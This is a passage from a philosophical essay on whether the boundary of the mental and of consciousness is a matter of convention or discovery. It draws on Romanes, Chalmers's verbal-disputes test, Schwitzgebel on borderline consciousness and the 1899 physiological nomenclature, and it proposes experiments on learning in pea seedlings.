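| A box jellyfish learns to dodge pale stripes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
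| A slime mould gets used to quinine | Unknown | No | Wording | No | Yes |
| A blindsight patient tells which way a light moved | Unknown | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Louis, asleep, believes that water is wet | No | Wording | Wording | No | Wording |
| A box with two holes sorts discs from squares | No | No | No | No | Wording |

Six of the eight unknown verdicts are in the column for experience. The other two concern the pea, and a successful replication of the maze experiment could change both to "yes". Experiments can't settle the cells marked "wording". For example, researchers already know that slime moulds come to tolerate quinine, but someone still has to decide whether this habituation counts as learning.

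Experiments also can't show which column to use. The frog's second wipe is mental if "mental" means purposive, but not if it means involving learning, and someone who knows this need not be missing any facts about the frog. Many people conclude that the boundary of the mental is conventional, meaning that someone has to choose it because there is nothing to discover. But "conventional" can refer to several different claims, some much easier to defend than others.

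### What "conventional" can mean

The most modest claim is that the mental has borderline cases. Baldness has them too, since nobody becomes bald by losing one particular hair. But a man with a full head of hair is not bald, whatever anyone decides, so a boundary can be vague without being a matter of choice.

Another claim is that people's use of a word has not yet settled whether it applies to a particular case. Maher thinks this is true of "conscious" and plants. Such cases, including the islanders' bomber, need not lie on a spectrum.

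People may also mean that those who disagree about whether something is mental agree on all the relevant facts and differ only about the word. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, illustrates this with Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*, who insists that the whale is a fish while admitting that it has lungs and warm blood. Ishmael and the naturalist Linnaeus need not disagree about anything except the word "fish". But whether a dispute is verbal depends on what the people in it believe. Someone who called whales fish because they thought whales had gills would be wrong about whale anatomy.

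The most sweeping claim is that "mental" names a topic that interests people rather than a division in nature. If that is right, even a precise definition that everyone accepted would be no truer than its rivals.

Klein's thesis that physiologists settled the frog dispute by convention is none of these. The convention he describes is a policy about what to treat as a sign of consciousness, and such a policy can lead people to a false conclusion.

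### An arbitrary line or none

In *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1884), Romanes tried to trace minds back to their origins and ran into the problem of where to draw the line. He had defined mind by choice, and held that only creatures that feel can choose. He then looked for the bodily counterpart of choice, and thought he had found it in the power to tell stimuli apart regardless of their strength. For example, a sea anemone under a forceful jet of water soon gets used to it and spreads its tentacles, but if a solid object gently touches one tentacle, the others close around the object.

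Insect-eating plants have the same power. The sundew ignores heavy raindrops but bends its tentacles around a speck of hair so light that Darwin doubted any human nerve would respond to it. The Venus flytrap, by contrast, snaps shut at a brief, delicate touch but did not react when Darwin slowly lowered a much longer piece of hair onto one of its triggers. Each plant responds to the kind of contact that its way of catching insects requires.

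Romanes did not believe that these plants feel anything. By his definition, then, they could not choose, although they had what he took to be the bodily side of choice. He admitted that this was a real contradiction but thought it unavoidable, because feeling and choice both "dawn gradually". Rather than draw an arbitrary line, he applied both words all the way down to the simplest organisms, knowing that they would lose their original meaning. He wrote that "we might as well call an acorn an oak" as speak of a flytrap feeling a fly. He thought this abuse of words was worthwhile because it reminds people that minds developed from things quite unlike minds.

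He still thought the distinction between mental and non-mental agents was valid. He pointed out that zoologists of his time could not decide whether the horseshoe crab belonged with the crabs or the scorpions, but this did not abolish the difference between the two groups. The example is of limited help because those zoologists were missing a fact, which is that the horseshoe crab is more closely related to scorpions. If minds emerge gradually, there may be creatures for which no undiscovered fact would settle whether they have minds.

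His examples show that the ability to tell stimuli apart comes in degrees, so any line through it would be somewhat arbitrary. They are not evidence that feeling also comes in degrees, because he thought the plants had none. An ability could improve gradually over millions of years, and the feeling that eventually accompanied it could still appear all at once.

By this time Romanes was also more cautious about learning as a test for mind. He conceded that the nerves of the stomach adjust its movements through experience, and that if the stomach were a separate organism, people might mistake it for a dimly intelligent one. He also thought that feeling probably came before learning, so a creature that fails his test might still have a mind. He regarded the test as a better guide to where non-mental action ends than to where mental action begins.

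### Doing without a criterion

In *Language as a natural object*, Chomsky (2012) compares "mental" with "chemical", "optical" and "electrical". Scientists use these words to pick out aspects of the world to study, without looking for the true criterion of the chemical or the exact boundaries of the optical. He uses "mental" in the same way, to cover roughly what it ordinarily covers. In *Naturalism and dualism in the study of language and mind*, he adds that he isn't suggesting that it makes sense to look for the true mark of the mental.

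This is a good description of how researchers work. Grau's group could measure how long a rat's leg stayed up without deciding whether a spinal cord has a mind. But a topic can turn out to have more unity than anyone expected. Lightning, the shock from an electric ray and the pull of rubbed amber do not look much alike, yet physicists found that all of them involve electric charge. Chomsky allows for this possibility for language, where he expects research to produce a concept that resembles the informal one and applies to something real. The comparison explains why scientists can manage without a criterion of the mental, but it is weaker evidence that no such criterion exists.

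The philosopher Joe Gough would rather get rid of the word "mental". In a 2021 essay, *The mind does not exist*, he argued that it can mean conscious, cognitive, psychiatric or immaterial, among other things. He thinks that using it leads people to carry assumptions from one subject to another where they don't belong. He accepts that many words have several related meanings and do no harm. For example, engineers and computer scientists mean slightly different things by "computation", and sharing the word helps them notice what they have in common.

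Gough's main example is mental illness. People generally consider perception mental, yet doctors do not class deafness as a mental illness. Gough explains this by saying that a mental illness is simply one that psychiatry is equipped to deal with. But the word "mental" leads people to suppose that such an illness is all in the patient's mind. He has often had to explain to friends and family that it can affect the body, though nobody is surprised when a heart problem causes trouble outside the heart.

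Mind Matters' hostile commentary *The Final Materialist Quest* (2021) quotes his suggested replacements, including "psychological", "cognitive", "psychiatric", "consciousness", "agency" and "memory". These would probably help in a clinic, but they would help much less with plants, because botanists who disagree about whether a flytrap has a mind also disagree about whether "cognitive" and "memory" apply to it.

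Gough also makes a stronger claim. He accepts that people think, feel and believe, but denies that any of this is mental. The ambiguity of the word doesn't support that conclusion, because if "mental" sometimes means conscious, then pains are mental in that sense. The philosopher Adam Toon, whose view Gough discusses in a later paper, is more willing to keep talking about the mind. He regards it as a useful fiction, an imagined private place that contains people's beliefs and desires.

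Curry ties the word "mental" more closely to the people who use it. He thinks everyone has a model of the mind, a largely implicit way of thinking about what minds contain, and that a thing is mental only relative to such a model. He imagines a depressed man called Bartleby, who regards his integrity as mental and his serotonin levels as merely physiological. After a course in neuropsychiatry, Bartleby comes to identify his depression with his serotonin levels, and so to regard those levels as mental. On Curry's view, the levels really are mental relative to Bartleby's new model, though they were not relative to his old one.

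Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could be wrong about what is mental by their own standards. Curry's discussion of scallops suggests a better version, in which people choose which features count as mental and then have to find out which creatures have them. If scientists discovered that scallops feel pain, he expects that people who regard pain as mental would become convinced that scallops have minds. These people would have been mistaken until then, because scallops had been feeling pain all along. Someone who chose experience as the feature that counts would still not know which creatures have it.

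### Forbidding the word

Chalmers offers a test for how much of a dispute is about words:

1. Forbid the disputed word and any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for something that the parties still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute.
3. If there is something, the dispute was at least partly about the facts. If there is nothing, it was probably verbal.

People with a real disagreement can usually state it without the disputed word. If they disagree about whether a man is a murderer, they can stop using that word and still disagree about whether he used the knife. But people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet usually have nothing left to argue about except how astronomers should use "planet". An important exception is that a language may have no other words for stating a real disagreement. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, forbidding it could leave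 people with a real moral disagreement and no way to state it.

Whether a dispute about the frog is only about the word "mental" depends on who is arguing. Pflüger thought that something mental went on in the frog's spinal cord, and Huxley did not. Without the word, they would still disagree about whether the cord is conscious. But someone who accepted James's test could call the second wipe mental while agreeing with Huxley about everything the cord does and feels. Without the word, these two would have nothing left to disagree about.

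The test separates two easily confused disputes about the pea. The first is about why seedlings grow towards a fan. Gagliano and Markel could do without the word "learn" and still disagree about whether they do so because the fan has come with light before. The second is about whether peas have cognition. If a new experiment settled the first dispute in Gagliano's favour, Fred Adams could accept the result and still deny that they do.

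For disputes like this second one, Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition its own label. Here, cognition₁ is the use of past events to guide present behaviour, and cognition₂ is the thinking with concepts and beliefs that Adams requires. After the imagined experiment, Adams can agree that peas have cognition₁, and Gagliano may well agree that they lack cognition₂. If so, they disagree only about which of the two should be called cognition.

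Adams and Gagliano might protest that one of the two must be what cognition really is. Chalmers replies that if someone already knew everything else about both, and knew how people use the word, learning which one was "really" cognition would add no significant understanding. But Adams and Gagliano could still disagree about what each kind of cognition explains. Adams might say that cognition₁ covers such a mixture of mechanisms that nothing interesting follows from having it. That disagreement would be about organisms, and they could investigate it.

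How we define a word can also have practical effects. Chalmers mentions "torture" and "marriage", where much depends on what a community or a court agrees to include. "Mental" may be another such word, since some people decide whether it is acceptable to eat an animal by asking whether it has a mind. But if they are worried that the animal might suffer, a definition that counts habituation as mental should not change what they eat.

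### The case for a natural kind

In a post on The Brains Blog, Maher observed that philosophers tend to require a theory of mind to exclude plants, rather than learning from the theory that plants are excluded. When they apply their theories consistently, the results are often awkward. According to Maher, Ruth Millikan's and Fred Dretske's theories of representation imply that all living things have representations, while those of Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom exclude not only plants but also every animal except human beings. One reader asked whether there was anything to settle beyond how we decide to use the word "mind". Maher was happy to treat this as a version of his own question, and to ask whether it is useful to say that plants have minds.

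Brentano wrote that disputes about what a term applies to are "not always useless quarrels over words", because people are often trying to find the natural boundaries of a class. Kriegel argues in *Brentano's Concept of Mind* that Brentano treated "mental" as a word for a natural kind, much like "water". On this reading, people first identify mental phenomena as the ones they know through inner perception, the direct awareness of their own thoughts and feelings. The word then covers anything with the same underlying nature, which Brentano took to be intentionality.

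This would explain an oddity in Brentano's *Psychology*. He gave six ways of telling mental phenomena from physical ones, including that mental phenomena are not extended in space and that they alone are objects of inner perception. He called intentionality the best of the six without explaining why. But when he introduced psychology's subject matter at the start of the book, he relied on inner perception and did not mention intentionality. Kriegel proposes that people use inner perception to pick out what they are talking about, and discover its intentionality when they investigate it. He acknowledges that Brentano never set out this scheme explicitly.

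If Brentano was right, people could discover that something was mental even though nobody had been inwardly aware of it. A state of the frog's spinal cord would be mental if it was about the acid in the way a thought is about its object, regardless of what people chose to call it.

Maher's doubt about "conscious" applies here too. The thoughts and feelings people know through inner perception are felt, depend on brains and, if Brentano was right, are all about something. The examples alone do not show which of these is the underlying nature. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) quotes the philosopher David Papineau on a similar problem about "consciousness". Papineau describes an Inuit community that has a word for whale oil and is introduced to a petroleum product that looks and works just the same. The word already covered the new product if it meant anything with that look and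 use, but not if it meant a substance with a certain chemistry. Papineau thinks there is probably no answer as to which it meant.

A defender of natural boundaries can reply that some groupings explain more than others. Linnaeus grouped whales with mammals, which also have lungs and warm blood. Ishmael calls whales fish, so he has to list these features as exceptions. Both can be right about whales, but Linnaeus's grouping is more useful to a biologist.

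Several of the definitions in the table do fairly well by this standard. If a process is nervous, a physiologist knows a good deal about how its signals travel. If an organism habituates, its responses are likely to recover after a rest, as they did in the slime mould. The use of information does worse, because in its broadest sense it covers processes that have little else in common. A grouping that is useful for studying nerves may not be useful for studying learning, so the standard can rule out poor definitions and still leave more than one. Researchers can discover which features go together, but as long as several groupings are useful, people still have to choose which to call "mental".

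### Can a creature be borderline conscious?

Defining the mental by experience seems to leave less to choose. On Strawson's view the boundary is sharp, so a jellyfish either has some experience, however slight, or has none.

Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness has borderline cases, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is something it is like to be the creature. Hazy experience, such as the confusion of someone who has just woken up, doesn't count, because it is definitely an experience. He argues that there are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates conscious things from the rest, or there are borderline cases.

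Someone who accepts either of the first two would probably still have to choose between the others. Someone who thinks every electron is conscious still has to decide whether every pair of electrons, or every scattered collection of particles, is conscious too. Someone who thinks nothing is conscious in the philosopher's sense will probably still want a more modest notion that distinguishes people who are awake from stones, and that notion will have either sharp or blurred edges.

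Schwitzgebel's main argument against a sharp line is that nearly all scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. In some theories, consciousness depends on how widely a brain shares information among its parts, and in others on how flexibly an animal can learn. None gives any reason to think that consciousness begins at one exact amount of sharing or flexibility.

A gradual change can have a sudden effect, as when cooling water freezes and many of its properties change at about the same time. Schwitzgebel points out that this does not reliably happen when people fall asleep or go under anaesthesia, and that the signs of consciousness do not all appear together at any point in a child's development or in the range of animal species. If consciousness switched on suddenly while almost nothing else changed, it would have hardly any effect on what creatures do.

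Alternatively, consciousness might begin with a tiny amount, just as someone with a single penny has some money. Schwitzgebel then asks which animals would have only that tiny amount. A lizard has complex vision, so if it has any visual experience, that experience is presumably fairly detailed. The same goes for ants and snails. A creature with only a tiny amount of experience would have to be so simple that counting it as conscious would mean counting nearly everything as conscious.

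This is the weakest step in his argument, because it assumes that an animal's experience roughly matches what its senses can do. If Michel and Lau are right about blindsight, people can discriminate many stimuli that they do not experience. A snail might likewise have rich sensory abilities and very little experience. That would be surprising, but there is little evidence against it.

The usual objection to borderline consciousness is that nobody can imagine it. Any state that feels even slightly like something is already an experience, so a state between conscious and not conscious seems impossible. Schwitzgebel accepts that we can't imagine what a borderline state is like, but he thinks it is unreasonable to demand that we do. By definition, such a state doesn't definitely feel like anything, so anyone who imagines what it feels like has imagined a different kind of state. He compares the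 objector to a schoolchild who rejects the square root of −1 because nobody can count that many sheep.

The philosophers Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have made more careful versions of the objection. Anyone who understands "bald" can picture a row of men with less and less hair, but Antony argues that nobody can construct such a row for consciousness. Any experience we put in the row is already conscious, and if we use brain states instead, understanding the word "conscious" isn't enough to tell us which ones are borderline. Schwitzgebel answers that this may only show how poorly we understand consciousness. In 1500, people might have thought that gold shaded gradually into lead and that there was a sharp line between living and non-living things, but the truth turned out to be closer to the reverse.

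This is a fair defence, but it gives no positive reason to believe in borderline consciousness. That reason comes from the premise that consciousness is, or directly depends on, some graded feature of brains. If being conscious is just having enough of that feature, it will have borderline cases, as baldness does. But if experience is something further that brains produce, it could begin abruptly even though its causes are gradual. Schwitzgebel recognises that someone who is certain the line is sharp can reject the premise on that basis.

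Even if Schwitzgebel is right, consciousness would not be conventional in any of the stronger senses. He thinks that "conscious" refers to one obvious property that pains, sights and thoughts share, and that only its edges are blurred. A person's toothache would still be a fact. There would be room for choice only about borderline creatures, and researchers would still have to discover which creatures those are. He suggests that they could be as simple as jellyfish or as complex as lizards, depending on which theory of consciousness is true.

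### Is there always a fact about experience?

Other writers doubt that "conscious" refers to a single property. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness*, argues that the word can point to many distinctions at once, depending on what the speaker has in mind, and suggests replacing it with more precise words. He does not deny that consciousness exists. Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, argues that people define consciousness with vague phrases, such as "what it is like", yet expect precision when they ask whether something is conscious. Anthis concludes from this conflict that consciousness does not exist in the sense that such questions assume.

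Anthis and Tomasik are right that the usual definitions are imprecise, but people often know from examples what they are talking about before they can define it. Nobody in 1500 could have defined gold precisely, and it was still a fact that some rings were gold and others were brass. To show that there is no fact about whether a jellyfish feels anything, Anthis would have to show that the examples of human experience have nothing suitable in common, which doesn't follow from the vagueness of a phrase. Tomasik's proposal to replace "conscious" with more precise words has a similar limit, because one of those words might mean feeling something, and people would then ask whether it applied to jellyfish.

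Even so, some disputes among theorists of consciousness may be verbal. Illusionists say that there are no conscious states, because such states would need features that nothing physical could have. Some physicalists reply that conscious states exist and need no such features. *Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism* argues that the two sides differ only about how to make an indeterminate term precise, and should stop looking for arguments to settle the matter. Gottlieb's *Verbal Disputes in the Theory of Consciousness* considers a similar diagnosis of another dispute, over whether a state is conscious only if the creature is suitably aware of being in it.

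The test of forbidding words is less helpful here. Suppose two people agree on everything about a mouse's brain and behaviour but disagree about whether it is conscious. If we forbid "conscious", they can argue about whether the mouse has experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. If we forbid those phrases too, they can no longer state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks they have reached "bedrock", a real disagreement about something that cannot be put in more basic terms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that once people have settled what a creature can do, any further question about its consciousness is empty.

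The test can't settle the disagreement between Chalmers and Dennett, because both would expect us to run out of other words for stating the dispute at this point. Chalmers accepts that we then have to judge on other grounds whether a dispute is verbal. One such ground is what people want to know when the experience would be their own. For example, a patient about to have an operation under a new anaesthetic wants to know whether it will hurt, and would not be reassured to hear that the surgeons had agreed to call such patients unconscious.

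Dennett could reply that the patient is worried about distress, struggling and terrible memories, and that a complete account of these would answer the question. But an anaesthetic could paralyse the patient and prevent any memory from forming, and most people would still want to know whether the operation hurt at the time. Dennett would have to say that the answer lies in other facts about how the patient's brain was working, and that once those are known there is nothing left to ask. If he is right, Pflüger and Huxley would have had nothing left to disagree about once they knew exactly how the frog's spinal cord worked. If Chalmers is right, they could have known all of that and still disagreed about whether the acid hurt, and one of them would have been wrong.

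## Should the terms be settled first?

People who disagree about whether a frog's spinal cord or a pea has a mind often tell one another to define their terms first. They could mean any of three kinds of definition. A working stipulation says how someone will use a word in one study or discussion. Grau's group, for example, could decide to call a rat's leg "trained" if it stayed up longer than the leg of the rat's yoked partner. A stipulation can be inconvenient but not false. A definition by example points to clear cases and applies the word to whatever they have in common. A final definition gives a rule that decides every case, including the disputed ones, as a mark of the mental would. Most arguments for settling terms early support a stipulation or a set of examples, and hardly any support a final definition.

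### Choosing a sign before the experiment

No instrument measures experience directly. Chalmers (1998) argued in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* that every experiment on consciousness therefore rests on an assumption about which outward signs go with experience. He called such an assumption a bridging principle. The most common one is that people are conscious of whatever they say they are conscious of.

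Monkeys can't say anything, so Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues relied on the bars that monkeys pressed in response to what they saw. Chalmers thought that a broader principle lay behind this method, which is that information is conscious when it is directly available for controlling many kinds of behaviour. If a monkey could press a bar when a red light came on but could do nothing else about the light, we would suspect an unconscious connection. He called this availability "global", and set out the reasoning behind a typical study:

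1. Consciousness goes with global availability.
2. Global availability goes with a certain process in the brain.
3. Therefore, consciousness goes with that process.

Only the second step comes from laboratory research. Chalmers listed twenty proposals for what the process is, including activity in the cortex that repeats forty times a second.

He warned that the brain process can't then replace the principle as a test. Even if the forty-a-second rhythm always accompanied global availability in people, the same rhythm in a test tube would almost certainly not make the test tube conscious. Nor can researchers safely infer that a creature without the process is unconscious. This is a problem for Taiz's argument about plants, because researchers can link complex brains to consciousness only through other signs, such as speech or flexible behaviour. The absence of a brain is therefore not an independent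 test.

Chalmers's argument supports choosing an indicator early, which is different from defining consciousness. Two researchers can both use "consciousness" to mean experience and still disagree about whether bar presses show it. Lewes named his signs of sensation and will in advance, then dropped one of them, spontaneity, which brainless frogs lacked. Experimenters who name a sign in advance can still change their minds, but others can see the change and ask for a reason.

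Chalmers says that experiments cannot refine bridging principles, and later that the principles may change as research goes on. These claims are compatible because no experiment can check a principle against the experience itself, but an experiment can show that two principles conflict. When GY denied seeing a stimulus but still answered correctly about it, researchers had to decide whether to go by his report or his performance.

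### Do researchers share a subject?

*Why 'consciousness' means what it does* shows how little we learn from the word alone, using the example of a colleague whose book on consciousness might be about self-knowledge, the felt quality of experience or waking life. The philosopher Ned Block found the same problem in a volume of research papers. Several contributors thought the field was converging on one theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, replied that it was not clear that they were all using "consciousness" and "awareness" for the same phenomenon.

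In *Concepts of consciousness, kinds of consciousness, meanings of 'consciousness'* (2002), Michael Antony criticises writers who treat the three expressions in his title as interchangeable. African and Asian elephants are different kinds of elephant, but the word "elephant" doesn't have a separate meaning for each. Similarly, discovering two kinds of consciousness doesn't show that the word "consciousness" is ambiguous.

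Antony denies that "consciousness" is ambiguous in current theories of the mind. He thinks theorists share one rich notion of consciousness and emphasise different parts of it, much as "corrupt" picks out different things in a politician and a government without changing its meaning. In *Sidestepping the semantics of "consciousness"* (2004), he adds that people could confuse experience with the availability of information even if the word had only one meaning.

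*Why 'consciousness' means what it does* defends the ambiguity with the word's history. In the seventeenth century, "conscious" described people who knew something. Psychologists began to divide mental states into conscious and unconscious ones in the late nineteenth century, after they had started attributing to people states that those people could not know of directly. A conscious person can have many unconscious beliefs, so being a conscious person and being a conscious belief are different properties.

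Researchers can study a frog without first settling whether "conscious" has several meanings or one meaning with several parts. Either way, a physiologist who writes that the frog is conscious should say whether this means it is awake, can use information or feels something, which usually takes only a sentence.

### Critch's conversations

In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes trying to find out what people mean by "consciousness". Between 2008 and 2018 he had long, informal conversations, mostly with academics in cognitive science, AI and mathematics. He first asked whether they were conscious, and left out the three or so who said no or did not know. He asked the others how they could tell. If they answered with words such as "awareness" or "experience", he pressed them to describe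 the structure of the process in enough detail that he could in principle check for it in another mind.

He remembers hearing seventeen different answers in about thirty conversations, and no answer came from more than about three people. The answers included the mind's ability to examine itself, a sense of purpose, pleasure and pain, the feeling of being awake, and the sense of where one's limbs are. When he told people what others had said, more than 80% seemed surprised.

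Critch took few notes and reported the answers from memory. He suspects he remembers an answer more easily if more than one person gave it. But the main weakness is that he steered people away from "awareness" and "experience", the words they would naturally use for what they had in common. People who all mean the same thing by "money" would still give very different accounts of how it works. The conversations are therefore better evidence that people disagree about what consciousness involves than that they use the word for different things.

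A follow-up question might have separated these possibilities. Suppose someone says that consciousness is the sense of where one's limbs are. She could be asked whether a patient who has lost that sense, but can still see and hear, is unconscious. If she says yes, she uses the word differently, and if she says no, she was probably describing part of her own experience.

Critch also noticed that nearly everyone valued whatever they were describing. He suggests that people can therefore agree that conscious beings matter without agreeing on what consciousness is, and that clearing up the confusion would break up their alliance. He now asks people to talk about "intrinsically valued cognition" or "formidable intelligence" instead. Those phrases may help people argue about which beings matter, but not find out whether acid hurts a frog.

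### Should the question about minds come first?

*Minds by Degrees*, a 2026 draft by Stafiniak and Claude, argues that we should find out whether something has a mind before we ask whether it is conscious. They are mainly interested in AI, and Claude is itself an AI system made by Anthropic. They think people who start with "Is it conscious?" force very different evidence, such as fluent speech and the lack of a brain, into a single yes or no.

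However, they don't propose to begin with a definition of "mind". They take the success of psychology as evidence that minds are a natural kind. In their view, a system has a mind to the extent that psychological explanation works on it and nothing simpler works as well. A weather-forecasting program may learn and correct itself against new observations, but crediting it with memories or preferences doesn't improve predictions of its behaviour. They argue that psychological descriptions do help with a large language model, since nobody can work out its attitude to risk from the numbers inside it.

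They conjecture that psychology works on a system only if it has five features, each of which comes in degrees. The system's parts work together as a whole, it can apply its representations to new situations, it corrects those representations, it uses the results of its own simulations, and its representations have content at several levels. They conclude that current language models have minds to some degree. They identify consciousness with something further, the continuous regulation that keeps a representation on its target over a few seconds, and think these models mostly lack it.

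Their order of questions depends on this theory of consciousness. If consciousness is a condition of a mind's representations, it makes sense to look for the mind first. But if a jellyfish could feel something without having the five features, anyone following this order might never ask whether it did. Strawson starts with experience because he thinks that only experiencing beings have minds. Both orders assume an answer to part of the dispute.

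The test is also harder to apply to Grau's rats than to the weather program. The psychology of learning helps to predict what a severed spinal cord will do after training, although the cord may lack some of the five features. Stafiniak and Claude accept that a case where psychology worked without one of the features would refute their conjecture. They could reply that the psychological description is dispensable because physiologists can explain the same behaviour by tracing the cord's cells. But in Lavaud and colleagues' work on mice, physiologists had to describe acquisition and recall before they could look for the cells responsible.

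*What Is a Mental State?*, an earlier essay from the same project, required that an account of the mental use no mental words. Stafiniak and Claude have dropped that requirement and now define "mind" by example. They say that the familiar subjects of psychology fix what the word refers to, and that research has to find out what those subjects share. The resulting theory could turn out to be wrong.

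### The neutral words of 1899

In 1899 the physiologists Beer, Bethe and Uexküll tried to replace the mental vocabulary of their field. In *Vorschläge zu einer objektivierenden Nomenklatur in der Physiologie des Nervensystems* ("Proposals for an objectifying nomenclature in the physiology of the nervous system"), they argued that we know sensations only in ourselves and attribute them to other people and higher animals by analogy. They thought we lacked even that analogy for lower animals. They wanted physiologists to use separate words for the stimulus, the bodily process and any sensation. Psychologists could keep their old vocabulary, but researchers comparing the nervous systems of different animals were to write only about stimuli and bodily processes.

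| Earlier expression | Proposed term | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "Conscious" action | *Antiklise* | A response through nerves that earlier stimuli can modify |
| Reflex | *Reflex* | A response through nerves that is always the same |
| "Reflex" in a plant or single-celled animal | *Antitypie* | A response without nerves |
| Memory | *Remanenz* | The after-effect of a stimulus on later responses |
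| Organ of smell | *Stiboreceptor* | An organ that responds to certain substances from a distance |
| Organ of sight | *Photoreceptor* | An organ that responds to light |

Erich Wasmann, who studied ants, criticised the proposal. He had already warned that if scientists could not know whether an ant or a horse was aware of itself, they could not credit it with sensation either, and there would be no animal psychology. Uexküll (1900), in *Ueber die Stellung der vergleichenden Physiologie zur Hypothese der Tierseele*, replied that he and his colleagues had drawn exactly this conclusion. For example, instead of writing that an ant's memory of the nest's smell came back into consciousness, one could write that the excitation left in the ant's central organ by the nest substance took effect again. He thought the second version contained everything the researcher knew.

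But nobody had observed any such excitation either. Uexküll had replaced a guess about the ant's experience with a guess about its nervous system. The second guess is easier to investigate, which is a good reason to prefer it. Uexküll also relied on the claim that only a movement can cause a movement, so that a sensation can never explain what an animal does. Someone who thinks that pain makes a dog run away could not accept the new vocabulary as neutral.

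Beer and colleagues also built an assumption about nerves into their terms. They distinguished fixed from modifiable responses only in animals with nervous systems, and put all the responses of plants and single-celled organisms under *Antitypie*. A slime mould that gets used to quinine modifies its response, but their scheme has no separate word for this. The severed spinal cords of Grau's rats, by contrast, would count as capable of *Antiklise*, the category that was meant to cover everything physiologists had called conscious.

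The proposal attracted some attention at first, and Ziegler (1900) opened *Theoretisches zur Tierpsychologie und vergleichenden Neurophysiologie* with it, but physiologists and biologists otherwise largely ignored it. Beer had to leave science after a private scandal, and Uexküll gave up his earlier approach for a form of vitalism that emphasised the subjective side of animal life. Psychologists nevertheless treated the paper as a foundation of objective psychology in the first quarter of the twentieth century, apparently without noticing that its authors had abandoned it.

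"Photoreceptor", unlike *Antiklise* and *Antitypie*, is now an ordinary scientific term, and it solves a practical problem. Huxley had used "see" in two senses for frogs without cerebral hemispheres, but a physiologist can say that such a frog's photoreceptors still work without deciding whether it has any sensation of light. This is good evidence for introducing a working term where an old one has two senses, but it doesn't show that anyone should replace a whole vocabulary in advance.

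### The case against early definitions

Two letters in *Trends in Plant Science* in March 2020 criticised Taiz and colleagues for relying on definitions. Calvo and Trewavas, in *Physiology and the (Neuro)biology of Plant Behavior*, pointed out that biologists study living things without an agreed definition of life, and asked why intelligence, consciousness or cognition should be different. They added that rigid definitions often fail as science progresses, and that botanists and zoologists both use the word "physiology" although green plants and animals work very differently.

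A botanist can study an oak without defining life because nobody doubts that oaks are alive. Someone looking for life on another planet has to decide what would count as a sign of it. Whether plants are conscious is disputed, so people who ask that question likewise need an indicator of consciousness, though they can manage without a final definition.

The other objection is that a definition can decide the question in advance. Calvo and Trewavas accused Taiz and colleagues of circular reasoning for using an animal-centred definition to exclude plants. Maher, in *Experiment Rather Than Define*, traced the fault to Feinberg and Mallatt, whose work Taiz and colleagues had relied on. Feinberg and Mallatt had looked for the anatomy that consciousness requires, but they had surveyed only animals because they assumed that nothing else was conscious. Their results therefore could not show that plants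 are not conscious.

This is a fair criticism of the survey, but the definition was not at fault. The definition, which Maher quotes, requires only that some experience be present for a creature, however simple or faint. It doesn't mention brains or animals. Maher complains that it doesn't explain what it would be for something to be present for a plant. But people who want to investigate plants without prejudging the answer need a definition that leaves this open. Feinberg and Mallatt narrowed the inquiry later, when they chose which organisms to examine.

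Maher recommends applying the concept of consciousness to plants in experiments and seeing how well it works. Researchers might eventually find a "fitting successor" to the concept that suits plants better. But if the successor meant a plant's ability to combine many signals, researchers could show that plants had this ability and still not know whether plants felt anything.

### Defining by example

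Examples can explain a word without defining it rigidly. Schwitzgebel used them for consciousness in 2016. His positive examples included sensory experiences, vivid emotions and dreams. His negative examples included the release of growth hormone and knowledge that a person has but isn't thinking about. "Conscious" then refers to the most obvious feature that the first group has and the second lacks. He left difficult cases, such as simple animals, off both lists because he wanted the definition to keep them open to question.

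This method lets people discuss the same subject without agreeing on a theory of it. Huxley and Pflüger could both have accepted the lists and still disagreed about the frog. The method works only if the positive examples have one obvious feature in common. In his letter, Maher grants that we have some grasp of what experience is in our own case, but doubts that this grasp settles what would count as the same thing in a plant. Anyone who shares his doubt can still use the lists to say what they are asking about.

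A similar definition of "mental" would need different examples. Louis's belief, while he is asleep, that water is wet belongs among Schwitzgebel's negative examples, but many people would give it as a clear example of something mental, though Voltolini would not. If people can't agree on the lists, they can at least see where they disagree and carry on with a working stipulation. An author might write, for example, that "mental" will include stored beliefs for the purposes of one paper. No choice of examples will settle the disagreement between that author and Voltolini.

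### Does a pea plant have a mind?

Someone who asks this may want to know several different things, and experiments can answer only some of them.

| Question | Could an experiment answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does a seedling grow towards a fan because the fan has come with light? | Yes |
| If so, what carries the effect from training to test? | Yes |
| Does it help to say that the seedling expects light? | Yes, if the description leads to predictions of its own |
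| Does the seedling have concepts or beliefs? | Only after people agree on what would show this |
| Should we call what it does "cognition" or "mind"? | No |
| Does it feel anything? | Only with an assumption about which signs go with feeling |

The first question needs a better experiment than either Gagliano's group or Markel has done. It should start with seedlings that reliably grow towards the light, and include a group for which the fan blows equally often from either arm, wherever the light is. If the fan merely disrupts growth, it should affect this group as much as the others. The experiment would also have to be large. If 65% of trained seedlings really grow into the predicted arm, compared with 50% of the others, researchers would need about 170 seedlings per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Gagliano's first experiment tested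 26 trained seedlings.

If the effect turned out to be real, researchers could test whether the word "expects" adds anything. They might train seedlings with the fan and the light together, then run the fan several times without the light before the seedlings reached the fork. An animal's learned response usually weakens when the signal stops predicting anything. If the seedlings' response also weakened, but did not weaken after an equally long wait without the fan, then describing them in terms of expectation would have led to a correct prediction. A botanist might still explain the result entirely by hormones and growth.

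None of these results would settle whether to call the ability cognition. But if peas do learn to associate a fan with light, botanists could avoid that argument by reporting the finding without the word "mind".

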